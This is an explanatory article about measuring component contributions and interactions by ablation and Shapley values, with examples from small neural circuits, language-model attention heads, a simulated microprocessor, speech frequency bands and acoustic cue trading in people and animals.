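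The evidence comes from one network of 19 neurons. Its connections stayed fixed after each removal, whereas a brain can reorganise after an injury. The study therefore shows that a very simple circuit can produce a Sprague effect without reorganising, but it does not show how common such circuits are in brains.

### Estimating Shapley values in larger systems

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires measuring the network's performance with every subset of components intact, because a component can be restored to any subset of the others. Each component is either intact or removed, so n components have 2^n subsets, which is 524,288 for the 19 neurons and about 2 × 10^15 for the 51 connections.

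Researchers therefore sample random orders, removing the components one after another in each order and recording how much the performance changes at each step. Averaging over many orders gives an estimate with no systematic error, though halving the random error takes about four times as many orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders, or around 70,000 combinations of removals, and found that more orders gave consistent values. For the pairwise interactions, they could run only 100. They then ignored pairs whose interaction was close to the average, and they acknowledge that this arbitrary cut-off affects how many Sprague-like pairs they found.

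Sampling also lets researchers use the method when they cannot choose the damage. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* applied it to stroke patients, dividing the brain into 11 bundles of nerve fibres and the rest. Even these 12 parts allow 4,096 patterns of damage, so the study estimated the values instead of calculating them exactly.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) was an early application of Shapley values to the neurons of an artificial network. Its adaptive algorithm uses the results so far to decide what to measure next. Ghorbani and Zou used it to identify neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities, and neurons that make a network vulnerable to attacks. They recommend combining the values with other methods of analysis, which is sensible because a Shapley value does not show what a neuron computes.

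### Interactions in language models

Later methods estimate the interactions themselves. This is difficult because there are so many possible interactions, with about 75 million sets of five words in a passage of 100 words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that usually only a few interactions influence a model's output much, and that most of these involve few words.

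For example, given the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single score credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive. SPEX instead identifies the two words as a pair. Hiding only "never" turns the review negative.

SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which writes the performance as a sum of terms, one for each set of components. A term changes sign whenever one member of its set is removed. For the AND, OR and additive gates, the terms for A alone and B alone are all 0.25. The term for the pair is 0.25 for AND, −0.25 for OR and 0 for the additive gate, which is one quarter of the interaction in each case. The pair term therefore distinguishes the three gates, which the Shapley values do not. To find the large terms, SPEX chooses its removals so that each measurement mixes many terms, then separates them with techniques developed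 for correcting errors in noisy messages.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 words or other inputs. Kang and colleagues report that it predicted a model's response to new combinations of removals up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. But even an input with 100 parts required about 20,000 runs of the model.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large set of words interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of them to imitate the model's responses to random removals and extracts the interactions from the trees. The method works less well when a large interaction has no smaller ones within it. The simplest example is a gate with two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one is on, because its output has a pair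 term but no single terms.

They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from the first three, the middle three and the last three layers. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of heads intact, setting the others to zero and scaling up the remaining output to compensate. They used the estimates from these runs to decide which heads to keep. The pruned models answered more test questions correctly than models pruned with a method that gives each head a fixed contribution, and more than the best of 5,000 random choices.

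*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, while in the later layers most of the contribution came from interactions among heads in the same layer. If this holds more generally, single ablations are more trustworthy in early layers than in later ones.

The evidence is limited to one model and one subject, with 120 questions for estimating the interactions and 111 for testing. A random subset leaves out about half the heads in a group, so the estimates describe a heavily damaged model, not small changes to an intact one. The experiment could not detect interactions between layers in different groups, such as a late head compensating for a middle one. The comparison across depths uses squared terms, which do not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

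The same 2026 article applies SPEX to GPT-4o mini, which answered correctly only 8% of the time on a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer. A standard Shapley-based method attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. SPEX attributed them to a combination of "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", and replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors. This is good evidence that the words matter jointly. The article describes them as synergistic, but the replacements do not establish this, because redundant words would produce the same pattern.

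### A microprocessor, one transistor at a time

A large and reliable effect from removing one component can still suggest the wrong function for it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its individual transistors to the programs it runs, so researchers can compare a method's conclusions with how the chip actually works.

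Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. But removing some transistors stopped only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, these might be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

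Jonas and Kording call this reading "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that many programs can use. Removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong if Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs its operation to start up. A game outside those three might need it too. The test also covered only startup, because the simulation was too slow to play the games.

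In the microprocessor, removing a component can harm one task and spare others even if the component is not specialised for that task. The result reflects differences in what the tasks need, and a task is rarely a single operation. The heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed specific to maths word problems were likewise not specific to them, since removing them harmed plain arithmetic even more. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as the same calculation at every step, but they say that isolating one operation this way is extremely difficult in a brain.

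Jonas and Kording raise the objection that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains have more redundancy and can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences limit what the chip can show about brains, but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse. They add that if a method fails on a simple, fully known system, we need other evidence that it works on a complicated one.

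The objection partly applies to trained networks too. Removing a single transistor stopped every game nearly as often as it stopped none, while most attention heads in BERT could be removed individually with little effect. The chip is therefore a poor guide to how much redundancy a trained network contains. But the argument about specificity applies to any system whose parts perform operations that several tasks share, regardless of how redundant the system is.

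## Frequency bands in speech: how much one band matters depends on the others

In the 1920s the physicist Harvey Fletcher studied speech over telephone lines and other systems that pass only some of the frequencies in a voice. Predicting what a listener will understand is easy if each frequency band that gets through contributes a fixed amount, whatever else the listener can hear. The standard formula still makes this assumption, although experiments have contradicted it since about 1960.

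### The Speech Intelligibility Index

The formula is the Speech Intelligibility Index (SII), an American national standard that estimates what share of the information in speech a listener can hear. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Recognizing Monosyllabic Words* gives it as

SII = sum over all bands of w(i) × A(i)

where w(i) is the importance of band i and A(i) is its audibility. The importances add up to 1 and each audibility lies between 0 and 1, so the index also lies between 0 and 1.

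According to *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, a band's audibility rises linearly from 0, when the speech in the band is 15 decibels (dB) weaker than the noise, to 1, when it is 15 dB stronger. A band with an importance of 0.05 therefore adds 0.025 to the index when its speech and noise are equally strong. A curve that depends on the kind of speech material converts the index into a predicted percentage of correct answers.

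The independence assumption is that a band's weight, w(i), stays the same whichever other bands are audible. Any two bands then have zero interaction on the scale of the index, but they can still interact on the scale of correct answers, because the curve relating the two scales flattens near 100% correct.

### Multiplying error rates

The index grew out of an older rule about errors, which Li and Allen (2009), in *Multiband product rule and consonant identification*, describe and test. Fletcher played nonsense syllables through a filter that passed only frequencies below a cut-off, and through another that passed only frequencies above it. The error rate for the whole signal equalled the product of the two:

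e = e(low) × e(high)

He then assumed the same holds for many narrow bands, usually 20, each covering about 1 mm of the inner-ear membrane that separates frequencies.

The rule treats the bands as independent chances to recognise a sound, so the listener fails only if every band fails. If a listener makes 20% errors with the low band alone and 30% with the high band alone, the rule predicts 6% errors with both (0.2 × 0.3). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which gives the additivity the SII relies on.

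The corresponding scores are 80%, 70% and 94%. If the listener scores 0% with neither band, the interaction is 94 − 70 − 80 + 0 = −56 points. The score falls by 24 points without the low band and by 14 without the high band, but by 94 without either. Two bands that are independent by Fletcher's definition therefore look redundant to a researcher who removes one at a time and counts correct answers.

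The best evidence for the rule comes from Li and Allen, who tested it on 18 listeners with 16 consonants, each spoken before the vowel "ah" in weak noise. Averaged over the consonants, the predicted error was typically within 3 percentage points of the measured error, wherever they placed the cut-off.

The rule was less accurate for individual consonants. Only "p" and "k" fit it at every cut-off, and 40 of the 176 combinations of consonant and cut-off differed significantly from the prediction. With the cut-off at 2,164 Hz, the error rate was 16 points higher than predicted for "t" and 17 points lower for the "zh" sound in "measure". The discrepancy there was only 2.5 points when averaged over all the consonants, so the average fits well partly because opposite discrepancies cancel out. Li and Allen think the rule works when the information in speech is spread evenly over the frequencies,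 as it is for consonants as a group but not for a single consonant.

Their experiment also tested only divisions into a low part and a high part, not 20 separate bands. They consider the full test impractical and put the number of measurements at 20!, or about 2.5 × 10^18. But that is the number of orders in which the bands could be added. The number of combinations is 2^20, about a million, which is still far too many to test with listeners.

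### Equal importance, unequal scores

Humes and Kidd (2016), in *Speech recognition for multiple bands*, tested the SII with combinations of scattered bands. They divided speech into 20 bands, each with an importance of 0.05 according to the standard. Any ten bands give an index of 0.5, so if the bands are independent, any ten should be equally intelligible.

Listeners with normal hearing heard single words in quiet through nine different selections of ten of the 20 bands, and their scores ranged from about 26% to 83%. They did worst when the bands came only from the two ends of the frequency range or only from its middle. They did best with the two sets made up of every other band, scoring 82% and 83%. With all 20 bands they scored 88%, so removing half the bands lowered the score by only about 5 points when the remaining ones were spread out.

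Spreading the bands out could make up for having fewer of them. Listeners scored 73% with eight bands scattered over most of the range, about the same as with twelve bands in two solid blocks over a similar range (71%). Other selections of eight gave scores between 2% and 24%, but only four people heard those, because Humes and Kidd stopped the test when the scores were so low.

Humes and Kidd attribute these results to redundancy between neighbouring bands. A missing band does little harm if the bands on either side carry much the same information, but nothing can replace a whole missing region. They also checked whether the standard importances might be wrong by comparing them with values from the compound method, a newer technique explained below. They found that the two sets accumulate across the frequency range in much the same way, so inaccurate importances are unlikely to explain differences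 of more than 50 points.

Distant bands can also show synergy. Humes and Kidd describe earlier experiments by Warren and colleagues, in which people heard sentences through two narrow, widely separated bands. Typically each band alone gave less than 20% correct and the two together gave more than 80%. Adding the scores would predict less than 40%, and multiplying the error rates would predict less than 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The effect was smaller for single words, probably because sentence context helps listeners reconstruct what they missed.

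Li and Allen cite similar results from Grant and Braida, who added up the index values of neighbouring narrow bands and got a total about 18% higher than the value they observed for the bands combined. For bands that were not neighbours, the total was about 41% lower than the observed value.

### Holes in Mandarin speech

In the hole method, hearing researchers remove one frequency band, leaving a "hole", and measure how far the speech recognition score falls. The hole imitates a dead region in the inner ear. Like any single ablation, this method can make a band seem to contribute almost nothing when its neighbours carry the same information.

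In the Mandarin experiment in *Differential weighting of temporal envelope cues from the low-frequency region*, the experimenters processed the sentences roughly as a cochlear implant does, keeping only the slow changes in loudness within each of 30 narrow bands. They grouped these bands into five regions:

| Region | Frequencies (Hz) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80–502 |
| 2 | 502–1,022 |
| 3 | 1,022–1,913 |
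| 4 | 1,913–3,856 |
| 5 | 3,856–7,562 |

The sentences contained steady noise with the same average spectrum as the speech but 5 dB weaker. Two groups of five students repeated what they heard. The first group heard the sentences with no region removed, with one removed, and with two neighbouring regions removed. The second group heard only sentences with two regions removed.

With all five regions, the first group repeated 96.8% of the syllables correctly. Removing region 1 lowered the score significantly, but removing any one of the others did not. Removing two neighbouring regions always had a large effect:

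| Regions removed | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 47.7% | 42.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| 3 and 4 | 66.7% | 58.0% |
| 4 and 5 | 72.4% | 76.4% |

Removing regions 2 and 3 together lowered the first group's score by 36.3 points. If their effects were additive, removing each region separately would lower the score by about 18 points on average. The results look more like an OR gate, in which either region alone can provide most of the benefit of having both.

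However, five listeners are too few to conclude from a non-significant drop that there was no drop, and a score of 96.8% leaves little room to see what one region adds. Fletcher's rule that errors multiply gives a rough estimate of the drop that could have been missed. The error rate was 3.2% with all the regions and 39.5% without regions 2 and 3. Under the rule, the error rate without region 2 times the error rate without region 3 must equal 0.032 × 0.395, or about 0.0126. If those two rates are equal, each is about 11%, which is only 8 points worse than with all five regions. With five people, a drop of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The two regions may therefore carry different information and be redundant only in that listeners rarely need both to understand an easy sentence.

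The experimenters repeated the test on 20 other students, this time with white noise that rose and fell four times a second. Removing region 2 or region 3 alone did lower the score significantly from its starting value of 95.7%, and removing both lowered it to about 18%.

In white noise, removing two regions also seemed to do less damage when they were further apart, as one would expect if neighbours were redundant. But in each significant comparison, the more distant region also mattered less in this noise, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of importance.

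The experimenters summarised the scores by finding the five weights, one per region, whose sums best predicted the results. In steady noise the weights were 0.34, 0.19, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.11. Regions 2 and 3 had substantial weights, although removing either one alone had no significant effect, because the fit also used the scores from removing two regions at once. But the model has no term for interactions, so the fit spreads the effect of any redundancy across the individual weights.

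The weight of region 1 also varied with noise. It was 0.25 in an earlier experiment without noise, 0.34 in steady noise and 0.46 in fluctuating white noise. Region 1 includes the pitch of the voice, which distinguishes Mandarin words that otherwise sound the same. In 2014 Chen, Wong and Hu found that people still understood about 95% of Mandarin sentences in quiet when every word had the same flat tone, but only about 70% in noise. Removing the tones has little effect in quiet because listeners can use the other sounds and the context instead, but it has a larger effect in noise, which makes those cues less reliable.

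As in a neural network, the result depends on what replaces the removed part. The experimenters filled each hole with noise instead of silence, to mask any traces of speech at its edges. They acknowledge that low-frequency noise can also mask higher frequencies. Some of the damage from removing region 1 may therefore come from the noise that replaced it.

### The compound method

The hole method tests a band with all the others present, while playing a band alone tests it with the others absent, and the two tests can give different results. Ardoint and colleagues found that high frequencies contributed most to recognising English consonants when people heard one or two regions at a time. Shannon and colleagues removed regions instead and found that a low-frequency hole did the most damage. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how they divided the frequencies, so the difference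 in method may not fully explain the different results.

Apoux and Healy introduced an intermediate test, the compound method, in 2012, and Healy, Yoho and Apoux applied it to standard sentences and word lists in 2013. Yoho, Healy and colleagues (2018), in *Speech-material and talker effects in speech band importance*, used it with 21 bands and 60 listeners, in these steps:

1. Choose a target band and draw four other bands at random.
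2. Play a sentence through all five bands and count the key words that the listener repeats correctly.
3. Play another sentence through the same four bands without the target.
4. Repeat with new random bands. Each target band had 20 listeners, who each heard ten such pairs of sentences.
5. Subtract the average score without the target from the average score with it.
6. Divide this difference by the sum of the differences for all 21 bands, so that the importances add up to 1.

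For sentences spoken by one man, the average score was 62.7% with the target band and 46.8% without it, so a typical band added about 16 points.

In the notation used earlier, the quantity before step 6 is

c(i) = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)] over all sets S of four other bands

There are 4,845 such sets for each target, so the 200 pairs of sentences cover only a small random sample of them. The hole method measures the same difference when S contains all 20 other bands. The Shapley value is the average difference for each size of S from 0 to 20, averaged over all 21 sizes, whereas the compound method uses only one size.

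If the bands interact only in pairs, the effect of this choice is easy to calculate. Let a be what the band scores alone, and let T be the sum of its interactions with the 20 other bands. When the experimenter draws four of the 20, each interaction is present a fifth of the time. The methods then give:

| Method | Value of the band | If a = 20 and T = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Band alone | a | 20 |
| Compound method, four other bands | a + T/5 | 16 |
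| Shapley value | a + T/2 | 10 |
| Hole method | a + T | 0 |

A band with many substitutes therefore looks much more important in the compound method than in the hole method. The number of other bands is partly a practical choice. Yoho and colleagues used four because this kept scores well away from 0% and 100%.

The fixed size also explains why step 6 is necessary. The bands' Shapley values could not total more than 100 points, but the 21 bands add about 16 points each, for a total of about 334. The total is so high because each band is added to only four others, and it would add very little to the other 20. Step 6 gives a band's share of these differences, not its share of the intelligibility of ordinary speech.

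The compound method mainly added finer detail to the standard importance functions. Neighbouring bands can differ considerably in importance, but Humes and Kidd found that the broad distribution of importance across frequencies stays about the same. Yoho and colleagues suspected that the fine detail might reflect the individual speaker, since researchers have typically derived importance functions from recordings of one voice, usually a man's.

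They found that the speech material mattered more than the speaker. Functions for the same kind of material spoken by different people were more alike than functions for different materials spoken by the same person. The speaker still had some influence. The function was smoother with ten speakers than with one, and the important frequencies shifted between male and female voices.

### Importance and vulnerability to noise

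People understand clear speech almost perfectly, so researchers usually have to make the task harder, traditionally by adding noise, before removing a band has a measurable effect. Yoho, Apoux and Healy (2018), in *The noise susceptibility of various speech bands*, argue that adding noise mixes up two properties. A band may contribute a lot in noise because it carries important information, or because noise damages it less than other bands.

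Some methods add noise to individual bands and measure how closely the listener's success follows the noise level in each. This makes it even harder to separate a band's importance from its vulnerability to noise, which may be most of what these methods measure. The compound method avoids this problem by using fewer bands, instead of noise, to make the task harder.

To measure vulnerability separately, Yoho and colleagues adapted the compound method. They always played the target band with four random others, but added noise to the target band at six levels. They looked for the level at which the band's contribution fell to half its value in quiet.

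The band around 1,170 Hz lost half its contribution when the noise was 8.4 dB stronger than the speech, whereas the band around 250 Hz lost half when the noise was 4.3 dB weaker than the speech. When speech and noise are equally strong in both bands, the 1,170 Hz band therefore keeps more than half its contribution and the 250 Hz band less than half. The 1,170 Hz band would appear more important in an experiment using this noise, even if the two bands were equally important in quiet.

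The SII does not allow for this difference because it calculates audibility the same way for every band. Yoho and colleagues suggest giving each band its own relationship between noise and audibility. That would correct for vulnerability, but the index would still add up the bands' contributions, so it would not account for interactions between them.

Across 20 bands, importance and vulnerability were not significantly correlated (r = −0.24, p = 0.31). The six most vulnerable bands included the two least important bands and the second most important one. With only 20 bands, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but the result rules out using one property as a measure of the other.

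The white noise in the Mandarin experiment was much stronger than the speech at high frequencies, where voices have little energy. The weights of regions 4 and 5 fell from 0.20 and 0.15 in quiet to 0.06 and 0.02 in noise. In SII terms, this is mainly a loss of audibility, but a single weight for each region cannot separate a loss of audibility from a loss of importance.

A band's importance also changes when the interfering sound is other people talking. Bosen, Wasiuk and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frequency importance for sentence recognition* that frequencies between 600 and 1,900 Hz mattered more against two competing talkers than against noise, and those above 5 kHz mattered less.

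### Measuring the interactions directly

The compound method averages over a band's interactions without showing what they are. In another experiment, Bosen, Rogers and Browning measured the interactions between all 210 pairs of the 21 bands in the SII's critical-band procedure. Forty-one people with normal hearing identified words that contained only four or five bands, in many different combinations. Any one pair appears in only about 3% of random sets of four bands and 5% of random sets of five, so the method needs a great many words.

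They found both synergy and redundancy, and these interactions explained a substantial part of the variation in how accurately people recognised the words. Whether two bands were synergistic or redundant depended on how close they were in frequency and how similarly their loudness rose and fell over time. This extends the evidence from Humes and Kidd, who inferred that neighbouring bands were redundant from the scores for whole patterns of bands.

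Individual bands, especially those above 1 kHz, became less important once the analysis included interactions, as one would expect if synergy outweighed redundancy in these sparse words. In the pairwise calculation above, the compound method gives a band a + T/5, while an analysis that estimates the interactions separately gives it only a, which is lower if T is positive. In that case, an analysis without interactions would have included in each band's importance a benefit that bands provide only in pairs.

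The balance may well be different in ordinary speech. A listener who hears only four or five bands understands perhaps half of what is said, and one more band can let them recognise a word they would otherwise have to guess. A listener who hears all 21 bands gains little from any one of them. The same two bands could therefore show synergy when few other bands are present and redundancy when all of them are.

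### Whether the failures matter in everyday listening

Humes and Kidd do not see their results as a serious problem for practical uses of the SII, because people outside the laboratory seldom hear speech with every other band missing or with only its highest and lowest frequencies. Kryter made the same argument in 1962, after finding that the index failed for separated bands. The index works well where engineers and audiologists have mostly applied it. *Band importance for speech-in-speech recognition* describes the general approach of multiplying importance by audibility as very successful at predicting how well people understand speech in quiet and in steady noise.

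But Humes and Kidd also give a reason to doubt this defence. Many everyday sounds fluctuate, so a listener often hears speech in fragments, at the frequencies and moments where the background is weak. Listeners may therefore combine scattered bands quite often. Simple models based on audibility typically fail when other people are talking in the background, but this is only weak evidence that bands interact, because the listener must also work out which sounds belong to which voice.

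Whether the contributions of different bands simply add up matters for people with hearing loss, because formulas for prescribing hearing aids use the Speech Intelligibility Index (SII). Humes and Kidd suggest that scattered damage in the inner ear might do little harm to speech recognition, while the same amount of damage concentrated in one region could be devastating. An additive index would give two people with these different patterns of damage the same value if the bands they had lost were equally important. Humes and Kidd tested only young adults with normal hearing, so their suggestion about inner-ear damage remains a prediction.

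## Acoustic cues to a consonant or a stress pattern: when one cue stands in for another

Filtering out a frequency band removes everything in that band. Researchers can also alter a single acoustic cue and leave most of the signal unchanged. An acoustic cue is a measurable property of speech that listeners can use to tell one sound from another. But most distinctions between speech sounds have several cues, and one can often stand in for another.

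### Voice onset time and the first formant

To say "ba" or "pa", a speaker closes the lips and then releases a small burst of air. The vocal folds start to vibrate almost immediately after the burst in "ba" and noticeably later in "pa". This delay is the voice onset time (VOT). "Da" and "ta" differ in the same way, with the tongue instead of the lips blocking the air. *Infant preference for specific phonetic cue relations* (Hullebus, Gafos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Germans hear "d" when the VOT is around 10 to 15 milliseconds (ms) and "t" when it is around 40 to 50 ms.

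Another cue is the frequency at which the first formant (F1) starts. Formants are the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify most, and F1 is the lowest. F1 is low when the speaker releases the consonant and rises as the mouth opens for the vowel. Listeners can hear F1 only once the vocal folds start vibrating, and if that happens late, F1 has already risen. A long VOT therefore usually comes with a high F1 onset.

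The two cues have a trading relation, which means strengthening one can offset weakening the other, so the listener still reports the same sound. A syllable whose VOT is slightly too short for "pa" can still sound like "pa" if F1 starts high enough.

### Removing a cue from clear and ambiguous syllables

The following invented numbers show how often a listener might report "pa" instead of "ba":

| VOT | Low F1 onset | Neutral F1 onset | High F1 onset |
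|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 25 ms | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 40 ms | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the cues' effects add in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "pa" to the probability of "ba". VOT contributes −4, 0 or 4, and F1 onset contributes −1, 0 or 1.

Every syllable has some VOT and some F1 onset, so a researcher can remove a cue only by setting it to a value that favours neither answer, here 25 ms for VOT and the neutral onset for F1. Removing the F1 cue from a clear "pa" (40 ms, high F1) lowers the score from 99% to 98%. Removing it from an ambiguous syllable (25 ms, high F1) lowers the score from 73% to 50%. F1 contributes the same amount of evidence in both syllables, but VOT provides so much evidence in the clear one that losing the F1 evidence makes little difference.

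Whether the two cues appear to interact depends on the scale, as it does for components that add to a logit difference. In percentages, the interaction for the clear "pa" is −22 points, so the cues look redundant, but in log-odds it is zero.

Researchers usually measure trading by how far a change in one cue moves the boundary on the other, which is the point where listeners give each answer half the time. If VOT's contribution rises linearly between the values in the table, the boundary is at 28.75 ms with a low F1 onset and 21.25 ms with a high one, so a high onset makes up for 7.5 ms of VOT.

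A listener uses a cue if changing it alters the response to at least some sounds, but the listener may not need it. The listener in the table uses F1 but does not need it, because the responses still range from 2% to 98% when F1 is neutral. Removing a cue from a clear syllable tests only whether listeners need it. To find out whether they use it, a researcher also has to test ambiguous syllables.

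### German adults and infants

Hullebus and colleagues tested a full grid of this kind on 18 German adults, who heard nonsense words beginning with "da" or "ta" in all 48 combinations of eight VOTs (5 to 40 ms) and six F1 onsets (600 to 1,000 Hz). VOT had the larger influence, but a higher F1 onset also led to significantly more "ta" responses at VOTs up to 30 ms. Above 30 ms, F1 had no significant positive effect. An experimenter who altered F1 only in words with VOTs above 30 ms would have concluded that these listeners did not use F1.

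Unlike in the invented example, the cues did not simply add up in log-odds. In the fitted model, the effect of F1 shrank as VOT increased and reached zero at a VOT of about 33 ms. Hullebus and colleagues suggest that the most extreme combinations may have sounded less typical of a "t". Occasional wrong key presses could also have this effect, because they keep scores slightly below 100% however strong the evidence is. Hullebus and colleagues warn that differences so close to the maximum are hard to interpret.

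They then tested 24 German infants aged six months. In one condition the cues matched the trading relation, so short VOTs came with low F1 onsets and long VOTs with high ones. The other condition reversed the pairing. Each cue varied equally in both conditions, and only the relation between them differed. Holding F1 or VOT constant would have made the two conditions essentially the same.

Each series of words played for as long as the infant kept looking towards the side it came from. The infants looked for 10.06 seconds on average when the cues matched the trading relation and for 9.28 seconds when the cues conflicted (p = 0.018). The difference was small, and it was significant only for the first six trials of each kind. But it suggests that the infants were sensitive to the combination of cues, since neither cue alone could produce a preference.

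The infants may have preferred the matching words because these were clear examples of "da" and "ta" while the others were ambiguous, so looking times do not show which consonant they heard. Eimas tested discrimination more directly in an experiment published in 1985, using "say" and "stay". A longer silence after the "s" and a lower F1 onset are both cues to "stay". Four-month-olds distinguished the words when the two cues agreed but not when they conflicted, as one would expect if conflicting cues cancel out.

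Hullebus and colleagues could not determine whether the infants had learned the relation from hearing German or were born sensitive to it. They recommend testing younger infants, ideally newborns.

### Budgerigars that had never heard speech

Some theories hold that trading is special to speech, and that listeners combine VOT and F1 onset because they know, in some sense, how the vocal tract produces both. In 1981, Best and colleagues published influential evidence for this, using artificial versions of "say" and "stay" made of pure tones. People who heard the sounds as speech traded the cues, but people who heard them as whistles or computer noises did not. Other theories attribute trading to general properties of hearing, and explain such differences by people's long experience with speech.

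Flaherty, Dent and Sawusch (2017), in *Experience with speech sounds is not necessary for cue trading by budgerigars*, tested 25 birds whose experience of speech differed. Six grew up without hearing any, and seven regularly heard people talking. The other twelve were trained for months to imitate syllables, seven of them on syllables with "d" and "t" and five on syllables without these consonants.

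All the birds learned to peck one key for a clear "da" and another for a clear "ta". Each syllable occurred with both a low and a high F1, so F1 did not indicate the right key during this training. The experimenters then added syllables with intermediate VOTs and rewarded the birds for pecking either key.

The birds' boundary between "da" and "ta" was at a VOT of 46.8 ms with a low F1 and 33.3 ms with a high F1, a shift of 13.5 ms. The shift was 13.7 ms in the birds that had never heard speech and 10.5 ms in 19 people who heard the same syllables. The average for people excludes four who heard every syllable with a high F1 as "ta", whatever its VOT, so it leaves out the people F1 affected most.

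The result from the isolated birds is strong evidence that trading does not require experience with speech or the ability to produce it. The comparison between groups is less informative. Their shifts ranged from 8.0 to 16.8 ms, and with five to seven birds per group, the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.099) does not show that training had no effect. None of the trained birds learned to say the syllables, so the experiment could not test whether producing speech changes how a bird perceives it.

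People could still trade cues by a different mechanism from birds, and Flaherty and colleagues acknowledge that another study found no trading in monkeys between the cues that distinguish "say" from "stay". But Hullebus and colleagues cite evidence from people that also favours a general explanation. Spanish speakers show the same trading between VOT and F1 onset, even though F1 onset is a weak cue to the consonant in Spanish, where the vocal folds start vibrating soon after the release of a "p" or "t".

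### Stress patterns in people, budgerigars and rats

English speakers stress the first syllable of "permit" when it is a noun and the second when it is a verb. A stressed syllable usually has a higher pitch, is louder and longer, and has a fuller vowel. An experimenter can remove one of these four cues to test whether listeners need it, or remove the other three to test whether it is enough by itself.

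Hoeschele and Fitch (2016), in *Phonological perception by birds*, used both tests on people and budgerigars. They created two-syllable nonsense words, such as "puvo", with the stress on the first or second syllable. They removed a cue by giving both syllables the same value for it, such as a duration of half a second. Participants first had to learn to respond to one stress pattern and not the other, and only 20 of 31 people and three of six budgerigars did.

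Toro and Hoeschele (2016), in *Generalizing prosodic patterns by a non-vocal learning mammal*, repeated the experiment with 24 rats, all of which learned the task. Half received food for pressing a lever after words stressed on the first syllable, and the other half after words stressed on the second.

The table shows which altered words the successful learners could still tell apart by their stress pattern. "No" means their responses to the two patterns did not differ significantly.

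| Altered words | People | Budgerigars | Rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch removed | yes | yes | no |
| Duration removed | yes | yes | no |
| Loudness removed | yes | no (p = 0.073) | no |
| Vowel quality removed | yes | no | no |
| Pitch only | yes | no | no |
| Loudness only | yes | no | no |
| Duration only | no | no | no |
| Vowel quality only | no | no | no |

If the experimenters had only removed cues one at a time, people would have appeared not to need any of them, because either pitch or loudness alone was enough. The single-cue tests showed this OR-like pattern.

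The rats, by contrast, failed whenever a cue was missing. Toro and Hoeschele conclude that the rats probably needed all four cues together. They think it unlikely that the rats were listening for a single property that all the alterations disturbed.

Another explanation is that the altered words were too unfamiliar. During training, a stressed syllable always differed from an unstressed one in all four ways, so a word with only some of these differences was unlike anything the rats had learned to respond to. Hoeschele and Fitch suggest this explanation for the budgerigars' failure with single cues. The rats did recognise the stress pattern in new words made of different syllables, but those words had all four cues, so this success does not rule out the explanation.

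The individual tests also had too little statistical power to show that any one cue was indispensable. The rats made seven or eight more responses on average to the rewarded pattern than to the other when they heard new, unaltered words. The published statistics imply that a typical test with altered words needed a difference of about ten responses for significance. The rats could therefore have distinguished some altered words as well as the unaltered ones without the test detecting it.

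However, low statistical power does not easily explain the results as a whole. Across all eight alterations and both groups of rats, the average difference was only 0.2 responses in favour of the rewarded pattern, compared with 7.8 for unaltered new words. (The published means and standard deviations for two of the tests are almost identical, so one set may be a misprint.) Removing cues seems to have greatly reduced the rats' ability to distinguish the patterns, but the results do not show that every cue was necessary. They also do not show whether the rats needed all four cues or failed to recognise unfamiliar sounds.

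Training rats on words in which the cues vary independently could separate these explanations, because the test would then contain no unfamiliar combinations. *Short-term perceptual reweighting in suprasegmental categorization* describes a related design for people. Listeners heard 25 versions of "study music", which combined each of five pitch patterns with each of five duration patterns, and reported which word the speaker emphasised. The paper uses these responses to estimate how much weight listeners give each cue, without removing either one.

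### Judging one property while ignoring another

All these experiments measure how cues combine to determine a response, but they do not show how listeners process the cues. The same response percentages could come from a listener who assesses VOT and F1 onset separately and combines the results only when choosing an answer, or from a listener who cannot assess one cue without being influenced by the other.

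Researchers have a similar dispute about whether listeners process voicing and place of articulation (where in the mouth the speaker blocks the air) independently. In *Modeling processing dependences in speech perception*, Crowther compares mathematical models of listeners' responses to find out.

The psychologist W. R. Garner developed a more direct test, called speeded classification. Listeners classify sounds as quickly as they can by one property and try to ignore another. The experimenter compares their reaction times under three conditions:

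- Control: the irrelevant property stays constant.
- Orthogonal: the irrelevant property varies at random.
- Correlated: each value of the irrelevant property always occurs with the same value of the relevant one.

If listeners are slower in the orthogonal condition than in the control condition, they have failed to ignore the irrelevant property. This delay is called Garner interference. If they are faster in the correlated condition, they may be using the second property to help them decide.

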